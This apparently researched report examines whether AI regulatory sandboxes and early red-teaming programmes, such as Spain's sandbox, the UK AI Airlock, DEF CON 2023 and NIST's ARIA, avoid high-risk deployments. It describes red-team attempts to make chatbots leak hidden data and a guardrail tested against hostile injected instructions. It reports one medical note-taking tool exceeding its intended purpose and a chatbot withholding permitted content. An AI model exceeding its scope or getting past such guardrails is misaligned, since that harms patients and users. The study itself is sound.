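# Why AI governance pilots avoid the highest-risk deployments, and what that costs

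## What counts as a governance pilot, and what counts as a high-risk deployment?

A governance pilot is a limited trial of a way of overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), run partly to learn how that oversight should work at full scale. For example, in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a pilot evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), testers tried to make chatbots reveal the plots of television series. NIST (2025) told them that the task was a "stand-in" for other privileged content, including personal data, proprietary information and dangerous information. Someone who extracts dangerous information may use it to hurt people, and nobody can take it back, whereas a revealed plot spoils some of a viewer's suspense.

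Critics say gaps of this kind are typical because trials fill up with willing participants and low-stakes uses, so regulators learn least about the uses where failure would do most damage. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of ten years of supervised trials in finance, the law professor Allen argues similarly that the unrepresentative mix of participants limits what regulators can learn. She adds that the trials invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the firms it supervises. Whether the criticism holds for AI depends on what the pilots admitted and measured, and on what "high risk" and "easy" mean.

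### Three kinds of pilot

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Firms enter to find out how the law applies to a product that the law's drafters may not have foreseen. Regulators can observe a new technology closely and judge whether their rules still fit it.

The idea goes back to *FinTech Futures*, a March 2015 report on financial technology by Sir Mark Walport, then the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. He proposed borrowing the clinical trial from medicine. A firm would try out a new service on real customers, subject to ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and detailed oversight. The trials were to go ahead "without the threat of destabilising financial systems or jeopardising consumer protection", so the design limited harm from the start. Walport's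 list of borrowed features does not include a comparison group. Without one, a regulator can see that a supervised firm did well but has trouble telling how much the supervision contributed.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened its sandbox to applications in May 2016. More than fifty countries followed, according to research that Allen cites, and by 2023 there were about a hundred sandboxes worldwide, in fields including self-driving vehicles and legal practice. The UK and Norway set up AI-related sandboxes that focus on privacy law. The European Union later passed the AI Act, its main law on the technology, which requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave them until 2 August 2027 to get it running, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records.

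The Act's sandbox differs from the financial one. The provider (the organisation that develops the system) agrees a plan with the authority and carries it out before the product reaches the market. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects the everyday work to be testing, risk management and technical documentation, and points out that the authority cannot relax the law for participants. General EU policy on sandboxes is looser. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed common principles that allow temporary exemptions and call for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the Commission's proposal for those principles as a quiet attempt to simplify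 regulation from the bottom up. Learning about danger is only one purpose of a sandbox, and often not the main one.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. An early red-teaming programme gives testers access to a system and instructions to get past its safeguards. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) has red-teamers identify possible adverse outcomes and how they could come about, and stress-test the safeguards. The provider learns which safeguards fail, and the body that runs the programme should learn whether its testers, instructions and scoring are good enough to find the weaknesses that matter.

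Assurance covers testing, auditing or certification meant to give others grounds to trust a system. In a voluntary assurance scheme, a provider or a deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) chooses to undergo these checks. The results are for outsiders, such as customers, insurers and investors. A government that may later make the checks compulsory can also learn from the scheme what evidence firms can produce and what an audit costs.

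The AI Act's compulsory counterpart to voluntary schemes is the conformity assessment, in which the provider of a high-risk system demonstrates that it meets the legal requirements. The technical standards meant to support that process are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Auditors in Europe's voluntary schemes therefore have few official standards to audit against.

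### Testing the product and testing the oversight

A trial can show that a product works without showing the regulator how to supervise it. The FCA's sandbox proposal, *Regulatory sandbox*, describes how a firm might test automated financial advice. The firm would offer its platform to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how consumers interact with the platform and how its algorithm compares with human judgement.

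Those are facts about the product, but a regulator assessing whether human review is a good safeguard needs to know how many bad recommendations the reviewers caught, how many they missed, and whether they could keep up with a thousand times as many customers. If the algorithm performs well, the reviewers have almost nothing to catch, so the regulator learns very little from the trial about how well they catch errors.

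The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists a second review by a qualified adviser among the protections used in the sandbox's first two cohorts, along with extra capital and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a firm's systems). The FCA tailored the protections to each test, which is sensible for the customers involved but makes it hard to compare one safeguard with another.

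Most research on sandboxes has looked at the product side. Allen reviews a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, which examined whether firms in the UK sandbox raised capital, survived and obtained patents. It found that sandboxes help young firms raise money and innovate. However, investors may treat admission as a stamp of approval, regardless of what happens inside the sandbox. Allen's larger objection is that such data don't measure how sandboxes affect regulation itself. She is right about the measures she reviews, though regulators may have learned things that those measures don't capture.

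NIST set up ARIA to improve the quality of risk and impact assessments, so it is a pilot of oversight. A chatbot that reveals a plot twist has failed its user, but the failure is useful to the evaluators if their scoring detects it. If every chatbot had passed, the evaluators would not have known whether the chatbots were good or the tests were weak.

### What makes a deployment high-risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

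expected harm per use = probability of failure × severity of failure

Suppose one system fails once in ten uses, at a cost of £100 each time, and another fails once in ten million uses, at a cost of £100 million. Both have an expected harm of £10 per use. But in a trial of 1,000 uses, the organisers would see about a hundred failures of the first system and have only about a one in ten thousand chance of seeing even one failure of the second.

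The formula also does not show some things an overseer has to consider, including whether a mistake can be reversed. Correcting mistakes as they appear works for a wrong charge, which a bank can refund, but not for a customer's leaked medical history, which the bank cannot recall.

Scale matters too, both because more people are affected and because errors can coincide. A thousand offices that rely on the same model may all make the same error at once, whereas a thousand clerks make different errors on different days. A pilot in one office gives a fair idea of the error rate but doesn't show what happens when every office fails together.

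An attacker makes failure more likely. In ordinary use, the failure rate is an average over whatever people happen to type, but an attacker searches for an input that causes a failure and then repeats it. A weakness that ordinary users encounter once in a million uses can be exploited nearly every time after someone has found it and shared it.

A deployment is highest-risk if its failure would be severe, widespread or hard to reverse, or if someone is trying to make it fail.

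The AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, as a legal category. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the top level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems come next, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes into that class. A system can qualify if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires a third-party check. It can also qualify if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes exam scoring, sorting job applications and credit scoring. Below the high-risk class, some systems have only transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate the rest. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated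 products from 2 August 2028. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, according to their capabilities.

A system can be high-risk in this legal sense and still pose little danger. *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, from the German technology news site heise online, cites an example from the Commission's draft guidelines, a smartwatch whose AI detects the wearer's feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. A wrong guess about mood does almost no harm to a wearer who checks the reading in private. Using similar readings to judge staff would be far more serious, and an employer who did so would run into the ban on emotion recognition at work.

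A developer might test a general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, in its own laboratory with a connection to the internet. Annex III has no entry for this use, so the agent is not in the high-risk class, although the developer still has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models. Yet an agent that got into other organisations' computers could do widespread damage, and so could a person who took control of it. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) traced the rules' first enforcement test to events at AI laboratories.

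The mismatch arises because Annex III sorts systems by intended use, and sometimes by the kind of data involved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) classify a tool that infers early signs of disease from the way patients walk as high-risk biometric categorisation. A camera that infers the age and gender of foreigners at a border crossing falls outside that entry, because EU data protection law does not treat age and gender as sensitive characteristics. Neither classification depends on an estimate of how much harm an error would do, so a sandbox could admit only high-risk systems and still contain none of the highest-risk deployments.

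### Three ways a pilot can be easy

The stakes in a pilot may be low because the use itself is harmless, as with television plots, or because the organisers limit the possible damage, as the FCA proposed to do by capping the number of consumers. Selection rules can also keep the stakes low. *Learning from Practice* (2025), a comparison of sandboxes by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, found that they commonly favour projects that benefit individuals or society, partly to make sure that the chosen products pose no risk to either. Such a rule protects the public but also excludes the products from which a regulator could learn most about serious harm.

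The participants may be cooperative organisations that volunteer, hand over documents and want to comply. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to ARIA. Screening can narrow the group further. Allen notes that when an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products across borders, 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two went on to live testing. Every applicant had to satisfy the criteria of each country where it wanted to operate. Oversight that works with such firms may still fail with a firm that withholds its records or never applies.

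The test conditions may be benign. The organisers may exclude attackers, supply clean inputs, end the test after a few weeks or, as in the FCA's plan for automated advice, keep an expert on hand to catch mistakes.

A pilot can be easy in one of these respects and demanding in another. A hospital might try out a diagnostic system on emergency patients, where the stakes are high, but with a supplier that answers every question and a doctor who checks every result. ARIA had low stakes and volunteer participants, but its red-teamers tried to break the safeguards, which made the conditions harsher than ordinary use. It is difficult to say how much harsher, because a tester told to extract the ending of a sitcom has less reason to keep trying for weeks than someone after a company's secrets.

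## Which systems do regulatory sandboxes admit?

Spain ran the European Union's first AI sandbox. The government chose 12 systems for it, all of them high-risk, including facial recognition for crowds, credit scoring and a cybersecurity tool for the electricity network. This seems to contradict the critics, but that depends on what the providers had to do in the sandbox and which applicants the government turned away.

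### Spain's twelve systems

Providers submitted 44 applications by the deadline of 30 January 2025. In April, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced and briefly described the systems it had chosen in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). The descriptions contain no estimates of harm, so the last column below is a judgement about the harm a bad failure could cause.

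| Sector | System | A bad failure |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena: credit scores from bank transactions | Lenders refuse many sound borrowers |
| Essential services | A Galician research centre: processing of transcribed emergency calls | Help arrives late |
| Biometrics | Veridas: age checks at vending machines | A child buys tobacco |
| Biometrics | Herta Security: facial recognition in crowds | Guards detain the wrong person |
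| Employment | Adevinta: ranking of applicants on the jobs site InfoJobs | Many employers overlook the same people |
| Employment | Shakers: matching of freelancers to projects | A freelancer misses a job |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics: detection of incidents at transport sites | Staff miss a dangerous crush |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix: control of outside data reaching the remote management of electricity distribution | An attacker disrupts the supply |
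| Machinery | Airbus: answers to operators' questions about operating instructions | A worker follows a wrong instruction |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain: treatment of sleep problems at home | Poor sleep continues |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi: automated phone calls that monitor patients | Nobody notices that a patient is getting worse |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes: risk of metabolic disease | A doctor diagnoses diabetes late |

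Five of these come close to being highest-risk deployments in the ordinary sense: the emergency calls, the crowd recognition, the transport monitoring, the electricity tool and the patient calls. A mistake about an emergency or a sick patient can be fatal. The electricity tool has to work against people trying to defeat it. Crowd recognition checks every face that passes, so even an error rate of one false match per thousand faces would produce 50 false matches in a stadium crowd of 50,000.

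The risk from the jobs ranking is harder to judge. An applicant who is ranked low loses one vacancy, but if the ranking undervalues a certain kind of career, it does so for every employer that relies on it. Credit scoring raises the same problem. The vending-machine check seems to be in the class because it uses biometric data, though it might do about as much harm as a careless shopkeeper.

### How Spain chose, and whom it refused

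The Spanish decree *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) sets the rules for the country's AI sandbox. Applicants had to have a base in Spain and received no payment. The ministry scored each system on its innovation, its social or commercial impact, the explainability and transparency of its algorithm, its fit with the government's Charter of Digital Rights and the quality of the accompanying technical report. Small firms and start-ups earned credit for their size. The ministry also sought a mix of high-risk system types, maturity levels and kinds of company.

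Most of these criteria are sensible ways to allocate limited places, but those for explainability and documentation favour systems that are easy to oversee. A supplier with an opaque model and thin records loses points on both, although an authority will have to deal with such suppliers once the law applies to everyone. The preference for small firms, which did not exclude Airbus or Adevinta, has a similar side effect because a start-up's errors usually reach fewer people than a large platform's.

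The ministry's final decision, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), is unusually informative because it names the rejected applicants. It covers 41 of the original 44 applications, accepts 12 and rejects 29, and gives a reason for every rejection.

None of the seven possible reasons for refusal was that a system was too dangerous. Nine applicants failed because their documents did not show that their system was high-risk, which suggests that the ministry, if anything, favoured systems with higher legal risk. Eleven fell below a minimum score, either in total or for innovation or impact. Eight met the minimum but were not among the two best in their sector. Herta Security lost a second entry because each provider could have only one place.

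The limit of two places per sector kept out a generative AI tool that the Galician health service had proposed for searching and analysing medical records. The tool scored 67.5, higher than four of the successful applicants, including the freelancer-matching service, which got in with 54. Medicine had 14 of the 41 applications, while employment had four. Medicine received three of the 12 places because the ministry added one for an in vitro diagnostic, a device that tests samples from the body. To cover the legal categories, the ministry turned away some systems that could do more harm than those it admitted.

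BIAlert Sepsis is the clearest example. It warns of a condition that can kill within hours, so it is among the highest-stakes uses in medicine. It failed because its total score of 49.8 was too low. The other applicants' scores suggest a pass mark of 50, so it probably missed by 0.2 points.

Spain's sandbox also admitted no systems from several areas of the law. Both applicants in migration and asylum were rejected as too immature. The first also fell below every threshold, and the second, Findspo, had not shown that its system was high-risk. Findspo objected to the provisional decision without success. The only applicant under justice and democratic processes was rejected, as were both in education, and nobody applied under law enforcement. No rule excluded these areas, in which a public authority can use AI against someone who has little chance to object.

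The decree also made general-purpose systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) eligible for the sandbox, but the grounds for refusal indicate that the call accepted only high-risk systems. The closest thing to a general-purpose model in the final group was Airbus's assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini.

### What happened inside

The participants received training and advice and adapted their systems to the AI Act's requirements. They then went through what Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, calls conformity assessment simulations in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025). The simulations covered documents and procedures, such as risk management, data traceability and human oversight. They also covered technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. Under the decree, providers assessed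 themselves, and the outcome had no legal effect outside the sandbox.

Spain therefore admitted some severe uses but tested a fairly gentle form of oversight on them. Herta Security had to show that its facial recognition met the requirements. An authority that later supervises such a product will also have to check whether the provider's own assessment is wrong, and the provider may resist that check.

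The main published result is a set of 16 non-binding guides to the Act. Two are introductions, 13 cover technical requirements, and one is a checklist tool. According to the introductory guide for companies (AESIA, 2025), earlier versions predated the sandbox, and the participants' experience helped to improve them. The guide does not specify which systems led to which changes, so it is hard to judge how much the 12 cases contributed.

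The worked examples in the guides are hypothetical. They include an insulin pump that decides doses by itself and a program that estimates for the police whether a complaint is false. Both are more dangerous than most of the systems the sandbox admitted, and nobody applied in the police program's category. A company that follows the guides on these points is relying on reasoning about a harder case. That reasoning may be good, but the sandbox did not test it.

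Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed in June 2026, according to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), also from the Ministry for Digital Transformation. Neither this announcement nor AESIA's announcement of the guides gives an error rate or the number of faults that the simulations exposed. Readers would need those figures to judge whether the Act's requirements would stop a bad facial recognition system from reaching the market.

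### The UK's AI Airlock

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device. Its sandbox, the AI Airlock, ran a pilot phase from April 2024 to March 2025. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the pilot through four case studies. Phase 2 ran for another year and took up problems the pilot had left open: how to keep a product within its intended purpose when its behaviour can change, how to handle updates and monitoring after launch, and how to measure the performance of AI diagnostics.

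According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the agency admitted seven of 51 applicants to phase 2. About three quarters of the applicants were very small or small companies, and 68% of applications were for products at the prototype or pre-clinical stage. The agency chose the seven as a portfolio so that it could use several products to study the same regulatory problem.

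The stakes looked high on paper, since three of the seven products help to detect cancer. PANProfiler Colorectal and Octopath analyse images of tissue samples, and DeepX AI sorts skin lesions by urgency. Eye2Gene helps to identify genetic eye diseases. NHS England entered a tool that writes discharge summaries, Tortus AI entered one that listens to consultations and drafts notes, and Numan entered a conversational assistant for weight loss.

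Four of the seven (Octopath, DeepX AI, Eye2Gene and Numan) took part only in workshops, where regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and developers discuss scenarios. These discussions can expose unclear rules, but they cannot show how often a product misses a melanoma on dark skin, even though one of DeepX AI's questions for the programme was about monitoring performance across skin tones.

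The other three also went through virtual and "real-world" testing. MHRA uses "real-world" narrowly to mean that the product runs in its intended setting but separately from patients' care, on retrospective or synthetic data, and it states that this is not a clinical investigation. A tumour missed in such a test harms nobody, which is appropriate for an experimental product, but the test doesn't show what happens when a busy doctor acts on the output.

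The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and did the analysis themselves.

Even under these conditions, the Airlock found that Tortus AI's product went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. A note-taking tool would do this if, for example, it began to suggest diagnoses. A regulator that had looked only at the product's stated purpose would have missed the problem.

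One guardrail was meant to stop people from manipulating the system with hidden or hostile instructions. It reduced out-of-scope behaviour considerably in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real-world conditions, because users there were not trying to manipulate the system. The fall from 39% to 20% must therefore have come mostly from other controls. MHRA takes the result as a warning that developers may prepare for rare attacks and neglect the variety of ordinary use. That is fair for routine clinical work, but a test without attackers cannot show that the guardrail is unnecessary.

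The MHRA published no list of refusals like Spain's. It gave percentages for the applicants' size and stage of development but described their technologies only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check whether the 44 unsuccessful applicants' technologies were more dangerous than those of the seven admitted. Phase 3 has three years of funding. MHRA's *AI Airlock* says this phase is open to academics and developers of related technology as well as device manufacturers.

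A separate scheme may admit harder cases. On 23 November 2026 the agency and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the health service, opened applications for a mental health sandbox. It has no participants yet. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that some of these chatbots may count as medical devices and others may not.

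That boundary affects who will apply. A company building a therapy program for the health service will eventually need the regulator's approval, so it has good reason to join, but a company whose general chatbot happens to receive messages from suicidal teenagers at night may have no medical device to register. The second situation involves more people and less supervision, and a sandbox that relies on volunteers could easily miss it.

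### Norway and Utah

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox since 2021 in which it advises participants on privacy law. It chose four of 25 applicants in the first round. One was the national welfare agency, NAV, which wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work, to help caseworkers decide who needed a follow-up meeting. The authority found that the law allowed NAV to use such a tool to support decisions, but it was much less sure that NAV could legally train the tool on past claimants' records.

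A later round included PrevBOT, a Norwegian Police University College research project on detecting adults who groom children in online chats. Few uses are more serious, and the people the tool is meant to catch have strong reasons to evade it. Its admission to Norway's sandbox shows that sandboxes can accept police technology. But the work mainly concerned whether the researchers could lawfully use chat logs from criminal cases, which can be decided without knowing how well the tool works against someone who disguises his language.

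Utah allows testing that is closer to live use. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, the state can agree to relax enforcement of its rules while a company tests a product. The company must show that it has the technical competence to run the test, enough money to meet its obligations, and a plan to monitor and reduce the risks. It must also show possible benefits to consumers that may outweigh those risks, and limit the test's scale and length accordingly. One early agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, and a later one lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

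Utah's conditions allow dangerous uses if the company can make a case for them, but exclude companies that are poor, careless or unable to describe their own risks. Anyone who grants an exemption from the law would want such conditions. However, they mean that Utah can learn how a well-prepared firm handles a sensitive use, but will learn much less about how a badly prepared one does.

### What the law leaves outside

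Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation runs them. Spain's decree also barred them from its sandbox. AI Act sandboxes will therefore provide no experience in overseeing systems that select targets. Defence ministries may run their own trials, but the authorities responsible for the Act will not supervise them.

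The decree also excluded practices that the EU was planning to ban, such as social scoring and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. There is little point in testing how a product can comply with the rules if nobody may sell it.

Spain generally excluded police use of live facial recognition in public places from its sandbox, but made exceptions for searches for particular victims or missing children, for specific and imminent threats to life or infrastructure, and for suspects of serious crimes. These exceptions cover some of the most serious police uses of the technology. A provider could have applied with such a system, but the decision lists no applicant under law enforcement.

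The Act classes police, migration and asylum systems as high-risk but makes special arrangements for them. As passed in 2024, it requires their providers to register them in a non-public part of the EU database. When police are in charge of a sandbox test that uses personal data to prevent or investigate crime, a specific EU or national law must permit it. AI components already in use in the EU's large border and migration databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. A public list of police tools would help criminals, and personal data in police hands calls for strict limits, but together these rules make police and border systems slower to bring into a sandbox and harder for outsiders to study afterwards.

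The Act opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the entry conditions, as FARI (2025), a research institute in Brussels, points out. But FARI expects sandboxes to focus mainly on systems that are subject to legal requirements, because one of the main purposes of a sandbox is to help participants comply with the law. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent that falls outside the high-risk class has less to gain from applying, even if the agent could do more damage than a credit-scoring system.

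The EU will not have much more evidence soon about which systems sandboxes admit. Spain's first sandbox has closed, although the government's AI bill of 26 May 2026 allows further ones and AESIA plans new calls. Member states originally had until August 2026 to get a sandbox running, but the AI Omnibus gave them another year. Article 58 of the Act leaves the Commission to set common principles for eligibility and selection through implementing rules, while small companies and start-ups already have a right to priority access. If the national authorities copy Spain, their sandboxes will cover a wide range of legal categories but include few large providers. The Council's recommendation of December 2026 sets out common principles for sandboxes of every kind, but it is not binding, so it cannot make a government take on a harder case.

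### What the evaluations have counted

In the best-known study of sandbox outcomes, which Allen reviews, Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared firms in the UK's financial sandbox with similar firms outside it. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by half. The effects were similar when the economists compared early entrants with firms that entered later. All of those firms had satisfied the regulator at some point, so the regulator's choice of better firms cannot alone explain the difference.

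The study gives fairly good evidence that a sandbox helps firms. It does not measure customers' losses, bad products that the regulator stopped, or faults found in testing. Funding figures also cannot distinguish the effect of a safer product from the effect of admission itself, which investors may see as a stamp of approval.

The AI Airlock hired Woodnewton, a research agency, to evaluate the programme by surveying and interviewing people involved in phase 2. MHRA reports that they were satisfied with the method and with the chance to speak openly. They also complained about administrative work, and most consistently asked for clearer guidance from the regulator. The Airlock's technical experts thought testing should last six to 12 months, but phase 2 had allowed about five. These findings help MHRA run a better programme, but satisfaction is a weak sign of whether oversight works, since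 a developer may be happiest with a regulator that finds nothing wrong.

To measure how much harm a sandbox prevents, an evaluator would need to follow products after launch and compare those that had gone through the sandbox with similar ones that had not. With 12 systems in Spain and seven in the Airlock's second phase, such a comparison would not reveal rare and serious failures for years. A regulator could already take a more modest measure by planting known faults in a system or its documents and counting how many the sandbox process finds. This would work with a small group and test the oversight directly.

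### How far the claim holds

Regulatory sandboxes admit some high-stakes uses. Spain accepted several systems that could cause severe harm if they failed, and it rejected applicants that didn't show enough legal risk. There is much stronger evidence that sandboxes favour cooperative participants and test conditions that limit risk. Every participant in these programmes applied to join, Spain's providers assessed themselves, and the Airlock kept its products out of patients' care. The programmes include no military systems and almost none for policing or asylum. The riskiest cases in Norway and Utah show that sandboxes can admit such deployments, but there are too few to establish how well oversight works in them.

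| Programme | Cases admitted | Severest case | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | 12 of 44 applications, all high-risk systems | Emergency calls; facial recognition in crowds | Military and banned uses by rule; asylum, justice, education and a sepsis alert in selection |
| AI Airlock, pilot phase | Four case studies | Medical AI | Products that are not medical devices |
| AI Airlock, phase 2 | Seven of 51 applications, four of them in workshops only | Cancer detection, outside patients' care | 44 applications, not named |
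| UK mental health Airlock | None yet | None yet | Possibly chatbots without a medical purpose |
| Norway's privacy sandbox | Four of 25 applicants in the first round, with more later | Detection of child grooming | 21 applicants in the first round |
| Utah's AI programme | Companies with individual agreements | Prescription renewals | Companies without the money, competence or plan to manage the risks |

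## What do early red-teaming and safety testing programmes test?

Red-teamers try to make a product fail, whereas the people testing it in a regulatory sandbox usually want it to pass. This makes red-team tests harder in one respect, but the stakes can still be low. In the early public programmes, volunteers tried to get models to reveal hidden credit card numbers, describe imaginary landmarks and give away the endings of television series. Developers and government institutes test the most capable models for far more dangerous behaviour, including help with biological weapons, but much of that testing depends on the developer's consent.

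### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Microsoft also took part.

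According to the organisers' figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 in which they thought they had succeeded, and the judges accepted 2,702.

The 21 challenges included making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, claim to be human or explain how to spy on someone. None named weapons or malware. A few asked for any "harmful response", so contestants could have tried those topics but didn't have to.

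Contestants also chose their own challenges, and they favoured less consequential ones. The credit card number challenge attracted 2,350 conversations and the bad arithmetic challenge 1,668, but only 275 conversations went to false information about citizens' rights, such as how to vote or defend oneself in court. The contest format probably contributed to this. Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming* criticises the format for rewarding speed and familiar attacks, because anyone who spent time developing a new attack gave up points on simpler tasks.

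Contestants did not know which company's model they were attacking, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the final report would probably not compare the companies. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." The companies had joined only after pressure from the White House.

The report and a dataset of the conversations came out in April 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary, which says that the data do not identify the vendors. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra layers of protection. Readers can therefore learn what chatbots in general got wrong but cannot connect a failure to a particular safeguard. Some of the report's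 authors came from Google and Cohere, two of the participating companies, and all the partners saw the report before publication, although the authors describe their analysis as independent.

Anonymity also makes it hard to follow up on findings. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) argues that public exercises need an accountable response to what they find. People outside the companies can't check whether a vendor fixed a fault if they don't know which vendor's system had it.

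The organisers changed the design for the 2024 event. Participants examined a single model and practised reporting its flaws, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). *To Err is AI* (2024) records that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports. The model, OLMo, was openly published, so there was no vendor whose identity had to be hidden. The new design tested oversight better than the 2023 contest because the organisers could see whether outsiders' complaints were clear enough to act on.

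### ARIA 0.1

Humane Intelligence helped NIST with the red-teaming for ARIA in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. For a second exercise, the organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers to attack office software from four model owners.

The seven applications in the pilot were all chatbots built for one or more of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, allergies and preferences. In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel information.

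Every application went through three levels of testing. Model testing used a very short fixed script, with three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One prompt asked for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In red-teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally would and then filled in a questionnaire.

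NIST had seven annotators read 508 dialogues and apply 1,582 labels, 964 of which concerned risk. The most important risk question was whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, meaning a rule about what it could tell the user. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and in 111 cases they could not tell. For the other 223 risk labels, they stopped at an earlier question. A smaller set, which NIST calls calibrated, has 49 yes and 218 no answers.

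These counts mix scripted prompts, attacks and ordinary use, so they do not show how often attacks succeeded. Judging the output was difficult, even though the subjects were sitcoms, recipes and road directions. In the uncalibrated set, annotators who reached the guardrail question could not answer it 15% of the time.

NIST then combined the labels and the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published examples for three applications:

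| Task | What it stood in for | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | False statements made with confidence | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | Disclosure of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | Harmful bias | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest score across the three levels. NIST warns against comparing applications because each had a different task. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which explains the method, adds that the scores do not account for statistical uncertainty. The scores are based on 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions.

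The scores are also narrower than the word "risk" suggests, because they cover only whether an application was valid and reliable, meaning that it did its job consistently. NIST's *Real World Matters*, a set of slides about the programme, lists separate scores for safety and fairness, but the pilot did not produce them.

The television chatbot's overall score of 4.29 came from field testing, where users found it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. Their answers to the question about spoilers scored 0, the lowest possible risk, which fits a chatbot that withheld too much rather than too little. That evasiveness makes it a poor product for viewers, but it would be close to ideal for someone who needed to keep dangerous information secret.

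The closest measure of leaks is the annotators' score for guardrail violations under red-teaming, which was 5.40. This score was averaged with those for unnatural dialogue and superfluous content, which obscured it. It is also ambiguous, because NIST counted a violation both when a chatbot released prohibited content and when it withheld permitted content.

In NIST's tests, the meal planner did badly on the script but fairly well with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations: the users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the model may handle isolated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. An evaluator who used only one of the three levels of testing would have missed this disagreement, which NIST found without putting anyone at risk.

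### Why NIST used proxies

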